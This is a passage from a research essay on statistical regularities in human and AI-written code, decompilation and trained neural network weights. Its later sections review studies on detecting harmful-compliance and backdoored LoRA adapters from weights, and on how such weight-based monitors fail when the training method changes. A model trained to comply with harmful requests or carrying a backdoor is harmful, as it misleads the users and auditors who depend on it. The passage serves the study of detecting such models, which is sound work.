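### Regular code with less intention behind it

According to the explanation from regular code, regularity also reflects what the author intends, but AI code may be regular for other reasons. Improta and colleagues ran standard static analysers on all the functions, and one of the most common warnings for AI code was about unused function parameters.

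| Author | Unused-parameter warnings, Python | Unused-parameter warnings, C |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | about 27,000 | 17,435 |
| OpenAI model | 32,992 | 22,567 |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 111,703 | 87,606 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 213,264 | 52,932 |

DeepSeek and Qwen had received the parameter list as part of the task, and they often copied it without writing code that needed every parameter. This matters for the checkers that Engler and colleagues built, which assume that programmers don't write pointless code. A language model may check whether a pointer is null only because similar functions often do, so a contradiction between that check and the next line is weaker evidence of a bug. The lines are still inconsistent, though, so the checker's report may be worth reading anyway.

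Human code had different problems from AI code. Nearly half the warnings in human Python were about using parts of an object that convention marks as internal, which experienced programmers often do on purpose. Many of the warnings in human Java were about complicated control flow. Human C code had the most warnings about buffer overflows (29,164, compared with 14,231 to 22,454 for the AI models). GPT-3.5's Python had six times as many warnings as human Python about letting an attacker run system commands. A bug finder tuned to typical human mistakes would therefore look for the wrong things in AI code.

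The link between predictability and warnings also depended on whether a human or a language model wrote the code. The researchers calculated correlations, which run from −1 to 1, between each function's cross-entropy and its number of warnings, after masking names and controlling for function length. For human code the correlation was 0.05 to 0.06, so less predictable functions had very slightly more warnings. In Python it was −0.18 for DeepSeek and −0.14 for Qwen, because their most predictable functions were often boilerplate that triggered the same few warnings. These correlations are all weak, but they mean that an auditor who treats unusual code as suspicious could be checking the wrong functions when a language model wrote the code.

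A warning from a static analyser is not a confirmed bug, and nobody tested whether the AI functions worked as described. The results may also be out of date. When Improta and colleagues gave 600 of the hardest tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, a model from May 2026, its functions were 79% to 99% as long as the human ones, depending on the language. Its code had 933 warnings, compared with 947 for the human code, and the types of warnings were similar. The main remaining difference was in security, where 30.2% of Claude's functions had at least one warning, compared with 22.7% of the human ones. The researchers didn't report cross-entropy for Claude, so it is unclear whether newer models still write more uniform code than people.

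Human and AI code may also be growing more alike because people adopt the models' style. *code_transformed* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined over 20,000 GitHub projects connected to scientific papers. Language models tend to write names in snake case, such as `max_length`. The share of Python function names in this style rose from 40.7% in early 2023 to 49.8% in the third quarter of 2025. Some of these projects probably contain AI-written code, and some of the trends began before AI assistants became common, so the figures don't show how much people have changed their own style.

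### Old bugs in new code

A bug finder that infers rules from common practice works only if most of the code is right and programmers make their mistakes independently. AI-written code could undermine both conditions.

Guo, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bug Replicators*, took 546 known bugs from Java projects. For each one, they gave a language model all the code before the faulty line, asked it to continue, and compared the first line it wrote with the original bug and the later fix. In one case, a programmer meant to fetch data from two objects, `p1` and `p2`, but wrote `p1` both times, and GPT-3.5 made the same mistake.

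Across seven models, lines that resembled the bug were about as common as lines that resembled the fix. Guo and colleagues report that 44% of the models' bugs were identical to the historical ones, although the figures they list for individual models average about 37% and range from 15% for Gemma-7B to 83% for GPT-4o. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, copied the old bug in 37% of its mistakes.

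Memorisation probably explains much of this. The bugs came from well-known public projects, so the faulty code was likely in the training data. When the researchers repeated the test with faults from late 2021 to 2023, which the models were less likely to have seen, exact copies made up only about 21% of GPT-4o's bugs. GPT-4o still wrote slightly more lines resembling the bug than the fix, so it was unreliable even when it copied fewer bugs.

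The researchers also tried a majority vote, choosing from the seven models' answers the one most similar to the others. Among the chosen lines that resembled either version, 51% resembled the fix, so agreement between models was almost useless as a sign of correctness here. The models share much of their training data, and the surrounding code can lead them all to the same mistake.

Statistical checkers have the same weakness. As with pasted copies of a faulty function, their formula counts a language model's lines as separate judgements, although they all come from one set of weights. If a model often leaves out a necessary check, the rule requiring that check can fall to near the bottom of the list. There are some signs this could happen in practice. Improta and colleagues found 17,010 unchecked results in DeepSeek's C code, while code from each of the other sources, including humans, had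 fewer than 7,600 warnings about faulty checks of any kind.

The effect may be smaller on ordinary code. Guo and colleagues chose places where programmers had already made a mistake, and the models did much better on ordinary lines. GPT-4, for example, reproduced the correct line exactly in 30% of ordinary cases but only 12% of bug-prone ones. A model that always follows a good convention would make the convention easier to detect. Methods that don't count examples, such as looking for contradictions or starting from a past bug fix, are also less vulnerable to the effect.

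### What survives compilation

Compilation removes most of what programmers write for each other. A compiler turns source code into machine instructions that should behave the same way, so it has to preserve the calculations, the constants, the text the program prints and its calls to outside libraries. It drops comments. Names and types survive only in optional debugging information, which developers often remove before release to produce a stripped binary.

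Security researchers often have only the binary, so they use decompilers, tools that turn machine code back into something like C. Won, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *REBENCH*, give the example of a function that reads three numbers and adds them up. The original (slightly shortened) groups the numbers in a structure called `val`:

```
data val;
scanf("%d %d %d", &val.a, &val.b, &val.c);
return val.a + val.b + val.c;
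```

From the stripped binary, the decompiler Ghidra produces this:

```
int local_1c;
short local_18[2];
int local_14;
scanf("%d %d %d", &local_1c, local_18, &local_14);
return local_14 + local_18[0] + local_1c;
```

The structure has become three separate variables, which Ghidra names after their positions in memory. But a reader can still tell that the function reads three numbers and adds them. The call to the standard function `scanf` is still there, and so is the format string that specifies three numbers.

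Won and colleagues compiled each program at four levels of optimisation. At higher levels, the compiler may insert a short function's code wherever the program calls it, replace calculations with their results, or keep values in the processor's registers instead of memory. The program behaves the same, but the compiled code looks less like what the programmer wrote.

### Recovering names and types

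Tools can often guess the missing names from how a program uses its data. *The Evolution of Binary Decompilation in the Modern Era* (2026) describes early tools that did this with hand-written rules. For example, `strcpy` copies text, so a tool can label its two arguments as the destination and the source. Such rules are easy to understand but cover only the cases someone has thought of.

Statistical methods learn the connections from existing code instead. Raychev and colleagues built JSNice for JavaScript, and their early success at guessing variable names supported the idea that names follow from use. In 2018, Debin did this for compiled programs, predicting names and types together so that a likely guess about one variable can influence the guesses about others. In 2019, DIRE used a neural network to suggest names for the variables in decompiled code.

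These methods need programmers to be predictable, because the binary often leaves several possibilities open. Eight bytes of memory might hold two whole numbers as a structure or as an array, and the instructions that use them can be identical. *Decaf* (2026) notes that neural models can handle this uncertainty by learning a probability for each source program that could have produced the binary. The models then choose between programs that behave the same based on what programmers usually write.

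Names are still hard to recover. Won and colleagues tested seven open models from 2023 to 2025, with 13 to 15 billion parameters each. They scored the models by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of predictions that are right with the share of correct answers found. The scoring was generous. A model that suggested `get_file_name` for a function called `extract_trim_name` would get 0.8, because "get" and "extract" count as synonyms. Even so, most models scored only a little over 0.1 for variable names on ordinary 64-bit PC code and about 0.05 when the compiler had optimised it, and they did even worse on types.

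A model can score low even when it has interpreted the code correctly. Won and colleagues cite a finding that two developers choose the same name for the same function only 6.9% of the time. Programmers may agree on what a piece of code is for and still call it different things. Larger models would probably score higher. But results in this field can depend heavily on the test data. A tool called AsmDepictor scored 0.715 for function names in its developers' own test and only 0.05 in another group's comparison.

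Recovering code that runs correctly is easier than recovering names, at least for short programs. *SK2Decompile* (2025) describes a language model that first recovers a program's structure and then adds names. On HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises, 69.0% of its recovered programs passed the tests, compared with 56.8% for the general-purpose model GPT-5-mini. Optimisation mattered here too, with SK2Decompile's pass rate falling from 86.6% for unoptimised programs to 57.5% for those compiled at the highest optimisation level.

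### Plausible code that does something else

Recovered code can pass a few tests and still behave differently from the original. *When LLM Decompilers Recompile More and Preserve Less* (Liu, Raff and Micinski, 2026) checks for such differences by running original and recovered functions on large sets of automatically generated inputs. It uses 291 functions from real software libraries and 287 with publicly known security flaws. The table gives the results for two conventional decompilers, Ghidra and Hex-Rays, and several language models.

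| System | Library functions that compile | Library functions that behave the same | Known flaws that no longer cause a crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghidra | 75% | 74% | 0% |
| Hex-Rays | 81% | 78% | 1% |
| LLM4Decompile, rewriting Ghidra's output | 90% | 62% | 9% |
| SK2Decompile, rewriting Hex-Rays' output | 41% | 32% | 2% |
| GLM-5.2, rewriting Hex-Rays' output | 80% | 71% | 3% |
| GLM-5.2, working from machine code | 41% | 28% | 4% |

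When a function produced by Ghidra compiled, it almost always behaved correctly on the inputs tested. Where Ghidra can't determine something, it prints a placeholder such as `undefined4` instead of guessing what a programmer would have written, and sometimes the result doesn't compile. LLM4Decompile replaced the placeholders with ordinary-looking C. More of its output compiled, but a smaller share of the functions that compiled were correct.

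One function in the study converts a position in a sequence into coordinates on a grid. It divides the grid into bands six columns wide, though the last may be narrower. The original code therefore uses a fixed width of 6 to calculate where a band starts, and a separate variable for the width of the current band. SK2Decompile merged the two into a single variable. The result looks reasonable and passed all ten original tests, but none of them reached the last band. For position 100 on a grid 16 wide and 8 high, the decompiled code returned (8, −2) instead of (12, 6).

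The language models often added names of fields, types or functions that were in neither the original source code nor the decompiler's output. Among library functions that compiled, 53% of those with added names behaved differently from the original, compared with 20% of those without. Part of this gap may exist because harder functions lead to both more invented names and more errors, but the gap remained when Liu and colleagues compared functions of similar length.

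The last column of the table matters most to anyone looking for flaws. In 25 of the 287 vulnerable functions, LLM4Decompile's version no longer crashed on the input that exposed the flaw. The researchers trace such cases to details the model introduced, such as a different type, a changed constant or an extra check. Knowing what programmers usually write helps a tool fill in missing information, but a security flaw can be a place where the programmer wrote something else, and filling the gap with normal code can hide it.

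These results suggest that Ghidra can recover what a function does with few of the cues meant for readers, but that recovering the function's purpose, and how its author thought about the data, depends much more on human convention. Compiled code still reflects human habits, because the programmer chose the algorithm, divided the work into steps and called familiar libraries in familiar ways. The compiler adds further regularity by translating similar source code in similar ways. Stripped binaries therefore show that analysis is possible without names and comments, but not that it is possible without regular code.

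### How reverse engineers work

Professional reverse engineers rarely try to recover a whole program. A large binary can take up hundreds of megabytes, and most of it may be standard library code irrelevant to their question. They start with automatic tools that find the functions and map how data and control move between them, then look for the small part relevant to their question.

Experienced engineers reverse-engineer compiled programs largely by guessing. They run the program on different inputs, form a hypothesis about how it works, and look for an input that would prove the hypothesis wrong. There may be many ways to implement a feature, but they first consider the few that a sensible programmer would choose. It also helps to think in terms of the original language, with its variables and functions, and ignore details that the compiler added. Beginners often get stuck because they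 trace every instruction.

Suppose an engineer wants to find where a program decompresses images. Decompressing images involves a lot of arithmetic with fractional numbers, which is uncommon in many other parts of a program. A function that receives image data and does a lot of this arithmetic is very probably the decompressor, though either feature alone could belong to something else. The engineer can conclude this without understanding most of the instructions.

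An engineer can also start from the program's calls to the operating system. For example, a program that displays an error message when a user enters a wrong serial number has to call the operating system to open a window. The engineer can pause the program at that call and see which functions led to it. This method relies on a documented interface, and it would work even if the program's own code were very unusual.

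When a program is unfamiliar, engineers rely less on a programmer's likely choices and more on what any such program must do. Someone who extracts a file from an internet router may not know which processor the code runs on, let alone how its authors worked. But the program must contain loops, move data in memory and communicate with a network, all of which leave recognisable patterns.

This is a description of professional practice, not a controlled test, so it doesn't show how much each kind of knowledge contributes. It does suggest that statistical regularity is only one of several things that make binaries understandable. Engineers also know how the processor works, what the interfaces do and what the program is supposed to achieve. Researchers often compare trained weights with a compiled binary, but someone auditing a neural network may not have all the same kinds of knowledge.

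### Deliberately obscured programs

Some authors don't want anyone to understand their code. A company may want to protect its product from copying, and a criminal may want to hide what a malicious program does. They can transform a program so that it behaves as before but no longer has the forms that analysts expect, which generally makes analysis slower and less reliable for both automatic tools and people.

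Obfuscated code supports the claim that analysers depend on the kind of program they are usually given. Rice's theorem and related hardness results guarantee only that difficult programs exist. Obfuscation shows that people can deliberately make ordinary programs difficult to analyse without changing what they do. So ordinary code must be easy to analyse partly because of how it is written.

If a program becomes harder to analyse after it is transformed, that is only weak evidence that statistical naturalness makes the difference. The transformation may have made the program's text less familiar, increased the computation needed to work out its behaviour, or both. To separate these effects, researchers would need programs that look unusual but behave simply, and others that look ordinary but are hard to reason about, such as the short Collatz procedure.

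Obscured code can also have its own regularities. If many authors use the same tool to disguise their programs, analysts can learn to recognise its effects. Hidden instructions must also take a usable form before the processor can run them, and an analyst may be able to observe them at that point.

Most programmers want colleagues to understand their code, and this also helps analysers, even though the code wasn't written for them. An author who wants to prevent analysis can make the code hard to understand, or hide something in code that looks ordinary. An auditor who relies on regularity therefore has to consider whether the way a program was produced encouraged clarity or discouraged it.

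## Statistical regularities across many sets of trained weights

Developers have published so many trained neural networks that researchers can study them as a corpus, much as Gabel and Su studied open-source projects. Researchers call this weight-space learning. *The Reference Matters* (2026) defines it as using the trained weights of many networks as data, with the goal of predicting some attribute of a network directly from its weights. If weights had regularities closely tied to what networks do, an auditor might use them the way a bug finder uses common coding practice.

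### Why weights cannot be compared one by one

Take a small network with one input x and two hidden units, which are the units between the input and the output:

```
f(x) = 2 · ReLU(x) + 3 · ReLU(−x)
```

The first unit multiplies the input by 1 and the second multiplies it by −1. The network then multiplies their results by 2 and 3 and adds them up. For x = 4 the output is 8, and for x = −4 it is 12. Now swap the two units, together with all their weights:

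| Network | Incoming weight, unit 1 | Incoming weight, unit 2 | Outgoing weight, unit 1 | Outgoing weight, unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (original) | 1 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| B (swapped) | −1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Average of A and B | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A and B compute the same function but differ in every weight, so comparing them weight by weight would find differences that don't affect the output. Averaging their weights gives a network that outputs zero for every input.

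Reordering a layer's hidden units, along with their weights and biases, doesn't change the network's output. This property is called permutation symmetry. A layer with 512 units has 512! equivalent orderings, a number with 1,167 digits. In a ReLU network, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights also leaves the output unchanged. Gabel and Su removed a similar ambiguity from code by replacing names with neutral labels, but hidden units have no fixed order to base the labels on.

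Separately trained networks usually start from different random weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) notes that independent random starting points are nearly perpendicular. For two sets of a million random weights, the cosine similarity (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions) typically has a magnitude of about 0.001.

To compare such networks, researchers first align them, reordering one network's units to match the other's as closely as possible, for example by pairing units with similar weights. In the table, B's first unit has the same weights as A's second unit (−1 and 3), so an alignment method would pair them and undo the swap. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, presented three algorithms for aligning large networks. They then mixed the weights of two aligned networks in varying proportions. For two separately trained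 image classifiers, every mixture worked about as well as the originals.

*Mode Combinability* (2023) recounts that the original demonstrations of that result needed a particular way of normalising activations and networks 16 or 32 times wider than usual, though later work relaxed the normalisation requirement. Ainsworth and colleagues also give a counterexample to the idea that all solutions are equivalent after reordering. The strongest guarantees are for much simpler networks. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that, for certain networks without ReLU or any similar function, a path of equally good solutions connects any two perfect ones after reordering.

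Successful alignment suggests that two networks trained for the same task can learn much the same solution, as if two programmers had written the same code with different variable names. But an auditor can't learn from the alignment what the solution does.

### Singular values and low rank

Some properties of a layer don't depend on the order of its units. The layer's weights form a matrix, a table with one row for each unit and one column for each input. Some matrices contain much less information than their size suggests:

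```
1  2  3
2  4  6
3  6  9
```

Every entry here is the product of a number from the column (1, 2, 3) and a number from the row (1, 2, 3), so six numbers determine all nine. Such a matrix has rank one. Any matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices, and singular value decomposition finds a sum whose parts are perpendicular to each other. The sizes of these parts are the singular values.

If a few singular values are much larger than the rest, keeping only the rank-one parts that go with them gives a good low-rank approximation of the matrix. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million entries, but 16 rank-one parts need 16 · (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many.

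Reordering a network's units only reorders the rows or columns of its weight matrices, which leaves their singular values unchanged. Researchers can therefore compare singular values between networks without aligning the units first. The singular vectors can differ even between equivalent networks, because reordering the units reorders the vectors' entries.

Low rank is also the basis of LoRA (low-rank adaptation), an efficient way to adapt a pretrained network to a new task. It leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small low-rank matrix, called an adapter, to add to them.

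### The universal weight subspace hypothesis

*The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) proposes that networks of the same architecture end up using the same few directions in each layer, largely regardless of their task, data or initial weights. The study examined over 1,200 models, including 500 adapters for the language model Mistral-7B, about 500 vision transformers (image classifiers) and 50 versions of the language model Llama 3 8B.

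For each layer, the method stacks the weights from all the networks, subtracts an average, and uses singular value decomposition to find the directions along which the weights vary most. It keeps enough of these directions to account for a chosen share of the variation. Each network can then be rebuilt from the average, the shared directions and its own coefficients. In the simplest version, every column of a weight matrix is a mixture of the same few patterns. Each network still needs many coefficients of its own, because each column has a different mixture.

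In the Mistral adapters, most of the variation lay in 16 or fewer directions in every layer. To test whether the directions were really shared, the researchers used them to rebuild some networks from the collection and others that they had not used to find the directions:

| Networks | Score before | Score after rebuilding |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral adapters for nine unseen tasks | 73.7 | 72.3 |
| Vision transformers from the collection | 94.4% | 94.1% |
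| Five unseen vision transformers | 91.3% | 87.8% |
| ResNet-50 classifiers trained from scratch, unseen tasks | 81.0% | 77.9% |

The adapter scores measure how much the output overlaps with a reference answer, and the other scores are accuracies. The first result used directions from 450 adapters. The score was 55.8 with 50 adapters and 71.9 with 250, so a larger collection helps. Using the leftover directions instead of the main ones gave far worse results.

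The shared directions also let the researchers train a vision transformer for a new image task by fitting only about 10,000 coefficients instead of all 86 million weights. Accuracy fell from 92.8% to 90.1% on CIFAR-100, a set of small pictures in 100 classes, and from 98.8% to 90.1% on pictures of flowers.

The compression is impressive, but the lost accuracy matters for auditing. The error rate of the unseen vision transformers rose from 8.7% to 12.2%, a relative increase of 40%. The discarded directions therefore affected what these networks did, even though they accounted for little of the variation between networks.

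### How universal the subspace is

"Universal" is a stronger word than the evidence supports. Kaushik and colleagues compare networks only with others of the same architecture, because they know of no method for comparing subspaces across architectures. In many of their collections, the networks are also fine-tuned copies of one pretrained network, meaning that developers trained each copy a little further. Soon after the paper came out, commenters in lukeplato's Hacker News thread *The universal weight subspace hypothesis* (2025) raised this objection, asking whether it was surprising that fine-tuned copies of one network resemble each other.

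A shared starting point can produce a lot of similarity by itself. Suppose two developers fine-tune the same network, and each changes the weights by 1% of their overall length, in directions that have nothing to do with each other. The cosine similarity of the resulting networks is still

```
1 / (1 + 0.01²) = 0.9999
```

Subtracting the average of all the networks, weight by weight, would mostly remove the shared part. But when Kaushik and colleagues decompose only one side of a matrix, they also average over the other side, so much of the starting network can remain in the data. Adapters don't have this problem because they leave out the pretrained weights, although all 500 Mistral adapters were trained to work with the same base model. The collections can also be less varied than they seem. Dozens of the GPT-2 models come from a single account, and their names mostly refer to software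 projects such as Moodle and Jira.

Another commenter pointed out that permutation symmetry should prevent fully independent networks from sharing exact directions, since reordering the units changes the directions. This makes the ResNet-50 classifiers trained from scratch the most important test, but there were only nine of them. This collection was poorly suited to finding a shared subspace by the researchers' own measure, which combines the number of networks with signs of how well they were trained. The researchers also report good results for 20 image generators and for 20 networks trained from scratch to produce 3D shapes.

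Architecture may explain part of these results. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights across an image. Reordering units doesn't rearrange the positions within each grid. A third commenter argued that processing small patches of an image pushes the grids towards a few standard shapes, whatever the data. If so, the regularity is real but mostly reflects the network's design.

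The paper's theory doesn't settle this either. It shows that if tasks share a low-dimensional subspace, researchers can estimate it from T tasks with an error that has two parts. One part shrinks roughly as 1/√T, so four times as many tasks would roughly halve it, and the other comes from imperfect training on each task. Kaushik and colleagues state that the theorem doesn't prove that such a subspace exists, and that their method departs from its assumptions in several ways.

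Later work hasn't provided a clear independent replication. *Shared LoRA Subspaces for almost Strict Continual Learning* (2026) uses shared directions to learn a series of tasks, with up to 100 times fewer trainable weights than LoRA, but it is from the same group. *Position* (2026), which argues for treating weights as a type of data that AI can generate, calls the evidence for shared subspaces across datasets and architectures "still preliminary".

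One set of measurements suggests that the training method strongly affects how a model's weights change, even from a common starting point. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) compares the weight changes that six training methods produce. For each weight matrix, it measures the angles between the ten main directions of one method's change and those of another's, where 0° means a shared direction and 90° means nothing in common. Training on example answers and training only on selected good answers produced very similar changes, with a typical smallest angle of 6.7°. Between training on example answers and DPO (direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to prefer one of two answers), the smallest angle was typically 54.6° and the largest about 90°.

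The shared subspace therefore seems to carry information mainly about architecture, starting point and training method. Information about the task is in each network's own coefficients. Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't yet interpret the subspace's directions.

### Heavy-tailed spectra

Another regularity concerns only the singular values of a weight matrix W. Their squares are the eigenvalues of WᵀW, where Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. The spectrum is the distribution of these eigenvalues. In a large matrix of ordinary random weights, the spectrum has a sharp upper limit. Training usually adds a long tail of much larger eigenvalues, because it makes the weights depend on each other.

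Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney described this in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). They emphasise that a heavy-tailed spectrum doesn't require unusually large individual weights, since it can come from correlations between weights of normal size. They fit the tail with a power law:

```
density of eigenvalues of size λ  ∝  λ^(−α)
```

The exponent α measures how quickly eigenvalues become rarer as they get larger, so a smaller α means a heavier tail. Eigenvalues ten times as large are 100 times less dense if α is 2, and 10,000 times less dense if α is 4.

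The same range of exponents appears in many networks. *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019) reports on nearly 10,000 matrices from over 50 architectures. The exponent was between 2 and 4 in 70% to 80% of them and below 2 in another 10% to 20%. This result is perhaps the closest counterpart to the n-gram results for code, because it covers many architectures and doesn't depend on how the units are ordered.

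Martin and Mahoney interpret the exponent as a sign of how well a layer has been trained. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (Preen and Smith, 2026) summarises the usual reading: an exponent of 2 to 4 is healthy, one above 4 suggests that the layer is still close to random, and one below 2 suggests overfitting, which means learning the training examples too closely. Calculating the exponent requires no data, which is useful when a developer hasn't released the training set.

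Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality*, looked for a statistical explanation. They derived a score that uses only the weights of a network's last layer. With its one adjustable setting at the best value, the score is

```
constant + ½ · log(arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues / geometric mean of the eigenvalues)
```

For eigenvalues of 1 and 4, the arithmetic mean is 2.5 and the geometric mean is √(1 · 4) = 2, so the ratio is 1.25. For 1 and 16, the ratio is 8.5/4 = 2.125. Lower scores should mean better networks. The theory predicts an optimal heaviness for the tail, and the score doesn't simply reward a heavy tail, since it is lowest when all eigenvalues are equal.

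The correlation between this score and test accuracy was −0.71 for a large set of image classifiers, −0.66 for six Pythia language models and −0.77 for six Qwen3.5 models, where −1 would be a perfect inverse correlation. With only six models in a set, correlations of this size could be due to chance. The language models also differed greatly in size, from 2 billion to 397 billion weights for Qwen3.5, and larger models tend to be more accurate and have larger matrices. Wilson and colleagues note that the version of the score they used for language models isn't strictly comparable between models of different widths.

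The score correlated more strongly with test error when the researchers followed a single network through training, at 0.99 for the smaller of two Pythia models and 0.97 for the larger. For image classifiers, though, they had to choose one setting after seeing when test error was lowest. The score also failed completely for vision transformers and for networks that used dropout (randomly switching off units during training) just before the last layer.

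Heavy tails are thus related to training quality, at least in some families of networks, and may also be related to memorisation. Preen and Smith trained small networks on images and tables, then used a standard attack that guesses whether a particular record was in the training data. The attack generally worked better on networks whose spectra were closer to random, and its success was more strongly linked to the spectra than to the gap between training and test performance. But the spectra give only one risk estimate for a whole network, and don't identify which records it has memorised.

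### Predicting accuracy and training history

Researchers can look for regularities without starting from a theory by training a predictor on many networks. Unterthiner and colleagues did this in *Predicting Neural Network Accuracy from Weights* (2020), using 120,000 small image classifiers trained on four datasets. Simple statistics of the weights predicted accuracy with an R² above 0.98, meaning the predictions accounted for over 98% of the variation. The predictors could also rank networks by accuracy when those networks were trained on a dataset that wasn't used to train the predictors.

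Researchers have since built many such collections, called model zoos. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (2026) describes a model zoo as a systematically generated population of networks with records of their training settings, weights and performance. Learned summaries of the weights can predict a network's accuracy, how long it has trained and some of its training settings. The 2026 paper extends this to predict the final accuracy of a network that is still training.

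Recent methods account for the symmetries of weights. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) describes ways to treat functionally equivalent sets of weights as the same object, so that a predictor doesn't have to learn each ordering separately. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) compares methods on networks that classify small pictures. One method that accounts for symmetries has a Kendall's τ of about 0.89 on one collection and 0.94 on another, which means it puts about 94% and 97% of pairs of networks in the right order. However, it also uses each network's responses to a set of learned inputs, not just the weights.

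High prediction scores on a model zoo can be misleading because the networks are small and closely related. A zoo with varied training settings probably also includes some networks that hardly learned anything, which are easy to recognise. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) warns that predictions can be unreliable for other architectures and data, and that accurate predictions on these benchmarks don't show that a network is fair, private or robust.

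The most successful predictions for large language models are about their origin. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) uses singular values and directions to tell whether models come from the same base. The directions also vary with the amount of data and the algorithm used for further training. An auditor could use this method to check a developer's account of a model's origin, even if it reveals little about what the model does.

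Some researchers want to get a description of a network from its weights, rather than a score. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) gave a language model the raw weights of tiny transformers, about 2,000 per transformer, and trained it to predict their outputs. When it had to calculate a whole block of the network in one pass, its score stalled at 45%. A predictor that used only the block's input scored 45.1%, so the model had learned a shortcut that didn't use the weights. It reached 99% on new transformers after the researchers split the calculation into five steps and left the rest to ordinary code.

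This shows that a language model can learn to read weights, but mostly by doing the network's arithmetic rather than recognising familiar patterns. Kabra and colleagues also note that nobody has verified whether the structure found in small networks is as easy to recover in large language models.

### Harmful behaviour and rare behaviour

An auditor cares less about a network's accuracy than about whether it might do something unwanted. If safe behaviour had its own directions in the weights, the regularities above could help find or protect it. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested for such directions in five language models with 1 to 7 billion weights. They calculated how safety training changed each model's weights and used the main directions of that change as a candidate "safety subspace".

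They then trained the models further, either on 20,000 maths problems or on 4,000 harmful questions and answers. The candidate subspace contained about the same share of the weight changes from each kind of training. Keeping only the part of a change that lay in this subspace made both the maths training and the harmful training more effective than keeping only the part that lay in random directions.

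The researchers also trained models on a mixture that was 20% harmful, then tried to make them less harmful by deleting the main directions from the weight change. Harmfulness fell about as fast as when they deleted random directions, while maths ability fell faster. Any change along the main directions therefore seems to have a large effect, rather than these directions storing the model's values. The tests covered only linear subspaces, so safety could still have a more complicated signature.

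Paul (2026) reports a more encouraging result in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*. Paul made 38 adapters for a language model with 3 billion weights. Ten were healthy, eight came from training that rewarded harmful answers, and six came from training that rewarded unhelpful ones. Paul constructed the weights of most of the others directly, without training. A simple classifier that used singular values and directions separated every pair of these groups perfectly.

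The adapters trained towards harm complied with 26.6% of 330 harmful requests, compared with 11.2% for the healthy ones. Across 24 adapters, the classifier's score had a correlation of 0.72 with the rate of harmful compliance. This is direct evidence that weight statistics can carry information about unwanted behaviour.

But the healthy adapters were trained on example answers, while the harmful and unhelpful ones were trained with DPO. The angle measurements showed that these two methods can change weights in very different directions even when nobody intends any harm, so the classifier may have learned partly to recognise DPO. Comparing harmful with unhelpful adapters avoids this problem, since both were trained using DPO with the same settings, but the test set for that comparison had only five adapters.

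The classifier also failed completely on the adapters that Paul had constructed without training. It had been trained to recognise DPO adapters as abnormal, but it gave every constructed adapter a lower score than every DPO adapter, even though the constructed adapters were so damaged that the model could no longer write coherent text. Paul concludes that such a monitor works only for the training method it was calibrated on. Statistical bug finders have a similar weakness when the kind of code changes, but in Paul's test the direction of the signal also reversed.

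Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, also detected deliberately tampered adapters from their weights, using planted examples. None of these results shows that weight statistics can reveal an aim that arose unintentionally during ordinary training. *W2T* (2026), which presents a method for reading adapters' properties from their weights, advises against treating such tools as definitive judgments of a model's capability, intent or safety.

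Rare behaviour is especially hard to find with these methods, because they summarise what is common. If a network misbehaves on one input in 100,000, its accuracy changes by at most 0.001 percentage points, far too little for an accuracy predictor to detect. Methods that look for shared directions have the same problem. Suppose 500 networks each differ from the average by the same amount, and one of them differs in a direction that none of the others use. That direction accounts for about 1/500, or 0.2%, of the total variation. Kaushik and colleagues suggest discarding directions that explain less than 1%, which would remove this one.

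An auditor could instead search the discarded directions for anything unusual, much as a bug finder looks for exceptions to a rule. Kaushik and colleagues assume these directions contain mostly noise, but the extra errors in the rebuilt networks suggest they also contain useful information. The auditor would need many comparable networks, preferably trained from the same starting point. The auditor would also need a criterion for telling harmful differences from harmless ones, as a bug finder does for unusual lines of code.

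## Recurring features and circuits inside trained networks

An auditor can't use statistics of whole weight matrices to determine what a network does with a particular input. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability therefore try to work out which calculations the weights of individual networks perform. If networks contain anything like a programmer's idioms, these researchers should keep finding the same parts in different networks.

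### Weights as a compiled program

Chris Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), compares this work to reverse engineering a compiled program. The weights correspond to the binary, the network's architecture to the processor that runs it, and the activations to the computer's memory. A variable corresponds to a neuron (or unit) or to a feature, which is a property of the input that the network represents as some combination of neurons.

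A large program has too many inputs to try them all, but reverse engineers can still understand it because its code is a finite description of what it does on every input. A network's weights describe its behavior in the same way. But an instruction like `y = x + 5` means little until the engineer knows what `x` and `y` stand for, so the engineer has to divide memory into variables and work out what each one holds. Olah argues that someone studying a network likewise has to divide its activations into features. A circuit is then a set of weights that computes features from other features.

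A trained network resembles a stripped binary in some ways. It has no names or comments but keeps everything it needs to run, and a researcher can pause it, inspect any intermediate value and change any weight. But a stripped binary once had source code, so there is a right answer to what a variable was for, while a trained network never had any. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes this with a phrase of Olah's, saying that generative AI systems are "grown more than they are built". A binary also calls documented functions such as `scanf`, which an engineer can look up, but in a network people know in advance only what the inputs and outputs mean.

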